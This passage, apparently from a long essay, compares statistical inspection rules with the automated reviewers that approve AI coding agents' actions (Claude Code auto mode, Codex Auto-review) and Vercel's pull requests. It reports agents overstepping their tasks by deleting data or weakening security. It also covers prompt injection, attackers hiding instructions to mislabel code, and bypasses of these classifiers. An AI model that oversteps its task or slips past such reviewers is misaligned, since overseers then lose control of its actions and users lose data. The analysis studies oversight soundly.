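If defective parts reach Nexteer, it can impose "controlled shipping". At the first level, the supplier adds a separate inspection at its own factory, and can stop only after showing zero defects over the agreed period and showing that its corrective actions work. At the second level, an outside company performs a further inspection, normally away from the supplier's premises, and the supplier pays for it.

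### Ending by date or by result

An exit rule based on a date is easier to plan for, because managers know in advance how many reviewers they need and when those reviewers can return to other work. But time alone is poor evidence, because 90 days may cover a million parts on a busy line and only a few hundred on a slow one. The extra review also ends on that date even if the results are bad, unless somebody intervenes.

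When the exit depends on what inspectors find, extra review ends quickly for a good change and continues for a bad one. Solero Technologies' *Early Production Containment Commitment (EPC)* (2022) combines this condition with an agreed quantity or period. A supplier can normally end its own extra inspection after reaching it, provided that neither company has found any discrepancy.

The drawback is that a firm may never meet a demand for zero defects. Suppose a firm required 90 clean days in a row and restarted the count after every defect, not just those found in pilot runs. Dodge's formula works for days as well as items. If inspectors found a defect on 1% of days, the extra inspection would last 147 production days on average. At 5%, it would last about 2,000 production days, or roughly eight years, and the firm would probably abandon the rule.

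Such a rule also gives people a reason to overlook defects, since a clean record frees them from extra work. Solero Technologies reduces this problem by counting the defects it finds itself, and Nexteer does so by bringing in an outside inspector. In an office, the team that wants the new version released should not be the only one to judge that version's decisions.

The limit on full inspection in the 1988 military standard suggests that a date is better used as a deadline for rolling back a new version that hasn't passed review. For example, a canary might handle 100 decisions a day, with people reviewing every one. The new version passes as soon as 100 decisions in a row are correct. If that hasn't happened after 300 reviews, or three days, the operator rolls it back.

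| Error rate of the new version | Chance of passing within 300 reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 6% |

For a good version, the extra review ends once there is a result, usually after a day or so. If the version is bad, the release stops on the set date and the extra review ends with it. Staff do at most 300 reviews. The rule doesn't distinguish 0.1% from 1% very well, so an operator who cares about that difference needs a longer run. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising every mistake.

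### Where automated decisions may not fit

Dodge's formulas assume perfect inspectors, but human reviewers often miss errors. Missed errors get through and also lengthen the apparent run of good items, which ends full inspection too soon. If the inspectors on the 5% line from the first table catch only half the defects, they see a defect rate of 2.5%. Full inspection then lasts about 460 items instead of 3,358, and the share inspected falls from 90% to 40%. The defect rate after inspection rises from 0.5% to 4%, which exceeds Dodge's limit of 1.5%.

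The formulas also assume statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of a defect and no connection between one item's condition and another's. Software errors often violate the second condition, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case of a certain kind. If a change made in June causes a benefits system to mishandle students' applications, and few students apply in the summer, the system could pass 100 reviews in a row and then fail in September.

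Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the share of undetected defects even when production isn't under statistical control, though the limit is higher. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − f) / (1 + i × f), or 15.8% for i = 100 and f = 5%, more than ten times Dodge's figure. To reach it, somebody would have to sabotage the line by making only good items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. Each cycle would then have 100 good items followed by an average of 20 defective ones, of which the inspector would catch one, leaving 19 undetected defects in every 120 items.

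Few processes behave like that, and critics consider the figure unrealistic. In 1964 Hillier studied a process that runs well and then suddenly gets worse, which is closer to a bad deployment. For the same i and f, his formula gives an average of at most about 17 more defects than Dodge's limit would allow over the same stretch of production. This is much more reassuring, but an attacker who probes a fraud filter until he finds what it lets through is rather like the saboteur.

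Factory inspectors also catch defects before the items leave. If people review automated decisions only after they have taken effect, the operator can still use a run of good results to decide when to review less, but the limits on outgoing defects don't apply. Some decisions can't be fully checked. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, points out that Dodge's plan works only for tests that don't destroy the item. A lender has a similar problem with refusals, because it can test one only by making the loan.

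Batch inspection, like canary analysis, works poorly for very rare errors. The Department of Defense considered its sampling plans unsuitable where the acceptable defect rate is below 0.01%.

Finally, an inspector needs a clear standard. MIL-STD-105E defines a defect as any failure to meet a specified requirement, which works for the diameter of a bolt. The OpenAI staff who felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off had no such requirement, so they couldn't have counted defective answers. Robodebt's requirement was wrong, so officers who checked only that the averaging was done correctly would have passed unlawful debts, and any of the rules above would then have reduced the checking.

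## Claude Code and Codex: replacing human approval of agent actions

Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors recognise every defect. In a 2026 measurement by Anthropic, people refused about one in seven dangerous requests from a coding agent, a language model that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic had already built a second model to answer such requests in its own agent, Claude Code, and that August it made this model the default on several plans. OpenAI had released a similar option for its agent, Codex, in April.

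### How the second model decides

Both products originally relied on permission prompts. Claude Code asked before most commands and file changes. Codex worked freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where it could edit one folder and run local commands without internet access, and asked only before acting outside it. Users tired of the prompts could turn them off or write rules that approved whole groups of commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost anything.

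Under Auto-review, OpenAI's new option, a separate agent judges each request to leave the sandbox. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the damage the action could do. OpenAI separated review from the main agent because that agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat approval as an obstacle.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the project without a check, since developers can undo edits with version control (software that keeps earlier copies of the code). Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates for each stage. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt, and it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reconsiders only the blocked actions, reasoning step by step, and cuts false blocks to 0.4%. It also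 releases some actions that should have stayed blocked, which raises the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their automated reviewers different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the results of the agent's actions, though not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. When Anthropic added similar material, its classifier got worse at spotting overreach. But without that material, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

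In both products, the agent receives the judge's reason for blocking an action and looks for a safer way to continue. By default, auto mode also stops Claude from merging code that no human has approved, although some companies now automate that approval as well.

### OpenAI's snapshot

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
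|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The snapshot therefore clearly shows how much more convenient the reviewer is, but not how many of its 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This also tests convenience, because a reviewer can easily agree with users who approve nearly everything.

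Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured the catch rate mostly on synthetic ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which the agent exceeded its task, for instance by weakening security or destroying data. It refused 99.3% of cases in which planted text had tried to redirect the agent (prompt injection). The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to refuse. In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful sequences of actions. A sequence counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even a late one.

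If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, fewer than one of the 713 approved actions would have been dangerous. That catch rate is doubtful in real use. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, compared with 17% of real overreach. These are different kinds of action, but the gap is a reason to doubt that synthetic results will hold in practice. OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company says it does not guarantee security.

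### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

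The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person answer every prompt alongside the classifier would have added little, at least with prompts of this kind. The two together would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

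Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. Researchers call the testers' decline approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may include more people who clicked quickly from the start.

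If fatigue is the main cause, it limits how much a temporary increase in review can achieve with the same staff. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 17% to 5% finds fewer errors even when checking three times as many decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly concludes from modelling, without human participants, that a guard that refers more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer.

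### Approval in everyday use

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though an earlier Anthropic engineering post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves 99% of the requests it gets.

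Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read some of what Claude shows them. But many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to revise it. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes the option to reject a plan as staying in planning and telling Claude what to change.

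Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or turned off future approval prompts for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Those sessions had no review for auto mode to replace, so even a mediocre classifier is an improvement.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users review actions had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Part of the low catch rate may therefore come from badly written prompts,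 which a company can improve without removing the reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives pressure to deliver as another reason for repeated approvals.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did better in it, so its design choices deserve scrutiny. With 1,053 testers, the human catch rate of 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The classifier's 89% is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it showed many testers the same few commands, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

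The testers also had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Dangerous requests were rare, at one per tester, but they were common in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages, and people blocked 59.6% of those. For another 44 people, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left ten for the person to decide, including the seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, so removing harmless prompts didn't noticeably make people more careful.

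Yan's study differed from Anthropic's in that its sessions were short, its prompts were in plain language, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport unasked. The results don't show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that the 13.6% figure applies to one kind of prompt in one kind of session, and that people can do much better in other conditions.

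Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode, so the two groups may not be comparable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain the most dangerous work, and would show more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier does.

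Gusto also found that auto mode refused an action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but it could equally reflect false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Even with these doubts, auto mode has a wide margin over human approval in the main study. The testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so agents in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much harm. Agents do attempt more when nobody interrupts them, but Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit only about 25% more code changes. If the human reviewer were as careful as Yan's first group and the classifier missed 17%, agents in auto mode would have to attempt 2.4 times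 as many.

### Real cases and outside tests

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions by Anthropic's own agents, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

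In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

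*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the 253 actions examined, 93 were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory. They tested auto mode in its first weeks, before Anthropic strengthened it. Still, people often give vague instructions, so a miss rate measured on clearly dangerous commands probably understates how often the classifier fails in practice.

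Another limitation is that a judge that reads only the command can't tell what it will delete. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each action its own trial and rollback. The system first runs the command in a closed copy of the workspace, shows a second model what changed, and restores the earlier state if that model refuses. On 682 tasks, it let harm through in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so its result doesn't describe Anthropic's product. The proposed system also has to cut off the network during the trial, because a rollback can't recover data that has already left the computer.

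Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now sends the classifier information about whether any exists.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with all permission checks off, so the test shows very little about how well the classifier works. The result for Codex is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

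In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still get through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher has since bypassed auto mode in a small number of trials, and that Anthropic responded by calling the classifier a best effort and not a security guarantee.

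### The release in steps

Anthropic widened auto mode over about eight months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the first two dates in the table.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan, for users who switch it on |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
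| Late October | Default in most other Claude apps on the same plans begins to roll out |
| By late November | Default in Claude Code on every plan |

The change came more slowly for large companies. In August, auto mode stayed optional on the Enterprise plan and on cloud services to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic promised to email them before switching the default. Organisations with settings for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. The delay gives companies a chance to update their rules as well as their software. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes a director at Playtika, a games company, as saying that most governance documents still name a human as the approver.

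This release was better prepared than Robodebt, because Anthropic measured the human checks before it removed them as the default. But the early users had volunteered, and the later groups were divided by subscription plan, so no two groups were alike enough to compare. In August Anthropic could have given auto mode to a random half of new accounts for a few weeks and counted cases of serious harm in both halves. That would have avoided the main weakness in its comparison of flagged sessions.

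The classifier is itself an automated decision system, so updating it can also introduce new errors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch six of those and miss nearly two that the old one caught. An overall miss rate would not show these new errors, just as an average across versions does not show that a canary release is faulty.

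If an update goes badly wrong, Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely, and new sessions then start with manual approval. If Anthropic's server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Cloudflare does the opposite with its bot scores, letting traffic through when it has no working file. Each choice suits its product, because an agent can usually try again after a refused command, but people blocked from a website may not return.

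### Returning to human approval

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total during a session, Claude Code also pauses auto mode and asks the user. This increases human review very briefly, and like Dodge's return to full inspection, the increase starts because of a result rather than a release. Anthropic intends the pause to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

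Three blocks in a row are unlikely to happen by chance. If false blocks were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. In practice, false blocks cluster because an agent may need the same unfamiliar server repeatedly. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which a person can supply.

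The rule is less reliable as protection against a poor classifier, because the classifier's own blocks trigger it. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous requests in a row and the classifier judges each independently. With the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's study, it would block all three 70% of the time, but with the 30% rate that Ji and colleagues found, it would do so less than 3% of the time. Users would therefore be least likely to get a prompt when the classifier was missing the most dangerous requests. Only random checks of actions that the classifier approved would reveal such a failure.

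Codex similarly interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Counting only recent reviews helps in long sessions because old refusals drop out. Claude Code's total keeps growing until it reaches twenty, and false blocks alone would bring it there after about 5,000 harmless actions.

In Claude Code, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt with a single click. Dodge's inspectors, by contrast, might need to find 100 good items in a row before they could reduce inspection. Users may well pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks than to the routine prompts in Anthropic's study, but the study didn't test this, and a user who approves out of habit ends the extra review immediately.

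Some sessions are started by a script, so nobody is there to approve actions. Anthropic's engineering post says that Claude Code ends such a session when it reaches the limit. The documentation now describes a weaker response for sessions that have no way to request approval, in which the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working.

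## Vercel's code approvals: letting software skip human review in three steps

Claude Code uses a classifier to decide whether an agent may run a command, and Vercel, which hosts websites, uses one to decide whether new code may join its own website without a colleague's approval. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel introduced its classifier. All the figures for the experiment come from Vercel, which also sells the agent that gives the approvals.

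Vercel keeps the code for its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, customer dashboards and internal tools in one large repository. Engineers submit more than 400 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, and before the experiment a person had to approve every one. The average wait was 29 hours. Reviewers left no comment in 52% of reviews, and they rubber-stamped 18% of pull requests in under five minutes.

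Vercel's figures don't fully support its conclusion that mandatory review was "already theater", because a reviewer who carefully reads correct code also has nothing to write. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article on software teams, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and argues that review also spreads knowledge of the code. A team that stops reviewing could lose that knowledge long before faults increase.

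### The classifier and the fixed rules

The classifier is Google's Gemini, a language model that reads each pull request's title, description and code. It should label the request HIGH if the code affects logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and LOW for styling, tests, documentation, reorganised code and features that are still switched off. The model has to quote lines of the code first, then explain its reasoning, and give the label last. Vercel chose this order so that the label would depend on the code rather than the title.

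Vercel tuned the model to err towards HIGH because an unnecessary review does less harm than letting risky code through unread. The model labels 93% of pull requests that affect data integrity and 92% of those that affect security as HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes. The other 8% of security pull requests get a LOW label, although Vercel's policy requires a person to review all such code. The model also assigns LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code it reads, so a harmless-looking edit that breaks something elsewhere could pass without review.

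Some fixed rules override the model:

- A pull request that alters 100 or more files is always HIGH.
- Files with designated owners always need human review.
- Untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, never get automatic approval.
- If the model fails or gives an invalid answer, a person reviews the code as before.

The rule about authors matters because anyone who submits code can hide instructions to the classifier in it. The classifier can only return one of two labels, so a successful attack can only make it return the wrong one. Phamous and colleagues describe the worst case as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request, but an attacker would presumably hide the instructions in a harmful one.

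### Three phases

In the first phase, a shadow run, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as a note and each pull request still needed human approval. Vercel's staff compared the labels with their own risk judgements and adjusted the prompt for about three weeks until they were satisfied.

In the second phase, Vercel's agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment. Engineers could click "Incorrect?" to dispute a label, and staff added the classifier's confirmed mistakes to its tests. This way of finding errors takes little effort, but once labels decide which code needs review, it probably catches wrong HIGH labels more easily than wrong LOW ones. Engineers have a reason to dispute a HIGH label on harmless code because it makes them wait for a reviewer, but they can merge risky code labelled LOW at once if they say nothing. Relying only on these disputes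 would push the classifier towards LOW.

In the third phase, the agent approved LOW pull requests by itself. HIGH ones got a warning and still needed a person's approval. Engineers could still request a review of any pull request.

Each phase gave the classifier more authority across the whole repository at once. Automatic approval had no canary stage, and 61% of LOW pull requests skipped review in its first week. Vercel could have started with documentation alone, or with a random tenth of LOW pull requests. It may have relied on later safeguards instead, since Vercel's *Agent responsibly* describes releasing approved code in steps, with automatic rollback if the canary degrades.

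### Stopping thresholds

Before the test began, Vercel chose three results that would end it:

- engineers reverting (undoing) more than 5.1% of merged pull requests, three times the normal 1.7%;
- more than 7.2 rollbacks of the live site a week, also meant to be three times the normal rate;
- negative sentiment in the team.

Choosing the limits in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. OpenAI had no such limits in April 2025, when it had to weigh its testers' unease against A/B results it had already seen.

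Vercel's limits were loose, though. The normal revert rate of 1.7% includes HIGH code, and engineers reverted only about 0.4% of the LOW pull requests that people reviewed during the experiment. With 400 pull requests a week, a 5.1% limit allows about 20 reverts instead of the usual seven. If 58% of pull requests skipped review, the revert rate for that group could rise from 0.4% to about 6% before the overall rate reached the limit. A separate limit for LOW code would have been far more sensitive. Vercel mentions a 1% safety threshold in its results for unreviewed code, but doesn't list it among the conditions for stopping.

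The rollback limit had a similar weakness. It implies a normal rate of 2.4 rollbacks a week (elsewhere Vercel gives 2.8). If rollbacks happen independently at that rate, eight or more would occur in only about one week in 300, so false alarms would be rare. But if the rate doubled, only about one week in nine would exceed the limit.

The third condition had no numerical threshold. Engineers whose code merges sooner have a reason to like the system even if it is unsafe, much as ChatGPT's users liked being flattered.

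### The results

During the experiment, 671 LOW pull requests skipped review and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 had a review anyway, and engineers reverted two, or 0.39%.

A count of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Vercel calculated an upper limit with the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When nobody has reverted any of n pull requests, the condition is:

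p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives:

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 674.84 ≈ 0.57%

Vercel rounds this to 0.6%. A small trial can establish much less. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a pilot at the software company in which an AI system approved just over 100 pull requests and engineers reverted none of them. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 3.7%, more than twice Vercel's normal revert rate.

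The gain in speed is much clearer. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Half of the pull requests that skipped review merged within 0.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Pull requests per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week. The busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m. Pacific time, and more merges happened at weekends. Fewer colleagues may be around at those times to notice a fault.

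### Problems with the comparison

The 513 pull requests that Vercel calls its control group were reviewed because their authors or teams chose to have a review. Some teams like reviewing each other's work. Others probably asked for a second opinion because they were unsure of the code. If so, the reviewed group was riskier from the start, which makes skipping review look safer than it is.

The difference between the groups is also small enough to be due to chance. If the two reverts had fallen at random among all 1,184 LOW pull requests, both would have landed in the reviewed group 19% of the time. The results don't establish that the groups are equally safe either, because the Wilson interval for the reviewed group's revert rate runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. Distinguishing a revert rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% would take about 5,800 pull requests in each group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm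 and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Judging by Vercel's own figures, the reviewers do seem to have found things to change. They formally requested changes to 0.9% of LOW pull requests. If that is a share of all 1,184, they did so about 11 times in 513 reviews. At the same rate, they would have requested changes to about 14 of the 671 pull requests that nobody reviewed. Some requests were probably matters of taste, but 14 is many more than the two reverts.

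Reverts are an incomplete measure of harm. Engineers can repair a fault with another pull request, which doesn't count as a revert. Other faults take time to appear. Vercel gives the example of a cache (a store of temporary data) whose entries never expire, so it grows until the database holding it fails. At more than 400 pull requests a week, the LOW ones in the experiment may represent only about a month's work, and faults in the last of them had little time to appear.

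These problems remain even with many more cases. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system selects low-risk code, which should cause less trouble whoever reviews it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random and that counting reverts and incidents misses some harm.

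Vercel could have avoided the selection problem by requiring review for a random tenth of the LOW pull requests whose authors hadn't asked for it. That would have meant about 23 reviews a week, and the findings would have indicated what the other nine-tenths contained.

### Moving review to the riskier code

The experiment supports moving reviewers' time to HIGH pull requests more strongly than it supports abolishing review. If a fifth of pull requests are HIGH and engineers revert 0.4% of LOW ones, they must revert 6.9% of HIGH ones for the overall rate to be 1.7%. Without review, a HIGH pull request would then be about 17 times as likely as a LOW one to need reverting.

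Phamous and colleagues report what happened to the remaining reviews:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer each week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of large HIGH pull requests | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Reviews of HIGH pull requests that raise a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| HIGH pull requests that reviewers rubber-stamp | 12.4% | 11.9% |

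Vercel counted 261 HIGH pull requests, so the rise in security concerns is too large to be luck, though its cause is less certain. Reviewers had more time, but the agent had also begun posting a warning on each HIGH pull request, which might have prompted them to think about security even when they were busy. Vercel doesn't say how many of the concerns were real faults.

The rubber-stamping rate hardly changed even though the review workload fell by more than half, so approval fatigue can't fully explain careless reviews. Some of the time saved evidently went into writing more code rather than into reviewing.

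One rollback during the experiment followed an incident caused by a change to the site's redirects. The classifier had correctly labelled that pull request HIGH and sent it to a human, who reviewed it, missed the fault, and approved and merged it. A HIGH label shows the reviewer that the code is of a risky kind, but it may not identify the mistake.

One incident can't establish how often reviewers miss faults. Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage there, but that would be true wherever all code needs human approval, however good the reviewers were. Vercel's case is slightly more informative because much of its code was by then skipping review, and none of that code caused a rollback.

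### Updates to the classifier

The 671 unreverted pull requests are evidence about the version of the classifier that labelled them. If Vercel later edits the prompt or switches to a newer Gemini model, the experiment doesn't show how many LOW pull requests people should check, or for how long.

Each deployment has to pass tests against three kinds of hidden instruction, and Vercel staff track the classifier's accuracy, reverts and rollbacks every week. A modest shift in the ordinary labels could still escape notice. If an update moved eight pull requests a week from HIGH to LOW, and engineers reverted 6.9% of them, that would add about one revert every two weeks, far too few to reach any of the stopping thresholds. Running the old and new versions on the same pull requests would identify the eight straight away, and people could review just those.

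Meta's system has a rule based on results, but it applies to individual sources of code. Adams and colleagues explain that each set of instructions for one of Meta's coding agents needs a clean 60-day record before its changes can merge without human review. That means no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people, over a minimum number of merged changes. Meta caps how many changes each set can merge in a day, and it can pause or block a set that causes an incident. For some low-risk code that people write, Meta lets the author merge first and has a colleague review the code afterwards, which Vercel's three phases didn't include.

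Meta has also loosened its classifier's threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they give the approval rate (60%) only for the period after the loosening and note that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a comparable system at Rewind, a company that backs up customers' data. Rewind's risk assessment includes the risk that a model upgrade worsens the system's judgement unnoticed. A person has to approve every edit to the prompts or policy, and staff read a sample of the system's comments each quarter to look for drift. If they relied on that sample alone, a fault that appeared just after one check could last three months. North does not specify a level of extra review after an upgrade.

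Vercel plans to take more repositories through the same three phases. It doesn't say whether a new version of the classifier would have to go through them too.

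## Should human review rise after every deployment?

Whenever Vercel changes its classifier, it has to decide how many of the new version's approvals people should check. The simplest policy for any organisation is to review more decisions after every deployment and fewer again a few days later. Whether this works better than spreading the same number of reviews evenly depends mainly on how many faults begin at deployment and how many errors reviewers still recognise when they have more cases to check.

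### Reasons to check more

Faults seem to cluster after changes. Google attributes most of its incidents to releases of new programs or configuration, and Cloudflare's errors in November 2025 began 23 minutes after engineers changed a database's permissions. If so, a review in the week after a release is more likely to find a fault than a review in a week without one. But lists of incidents over-represent faults that somebody traced to a change. A scoring model that gets gradually worse as its applicants change may never cause anything staff would record as an incident. Outages may also cluster after changes more than wrong decisions do.

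Early review also provides labels, meaning judgements of whether each decision was right, long before outcomes such as loan repayments are known. A team with 2,000 reviewed cases can test every later version on them. But the labels are only as good as the reviewers' standard, and Robodebt's standard was wrong. A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may also simply agree with it. The operator can hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, but each review then takes longer.

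A third argument is that mistakes are easiest to reverse early. If a fault causes 10 wrong decisions a day, an operator who finds it after five days has 50 to correct, and one who finds it after 60 days has 600. By then, staff may also have adapted other systems to the new version, making it harder to withdraw. However, this argument supports early detection by any method, and automatic alarms on a canary cost less than reviewers wherever a computer can recognise the fault. The argument also does not apply to decisions that nobody can reverse, such as refusing a tenant a flat that then goes to someone else.

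### Reasons not to

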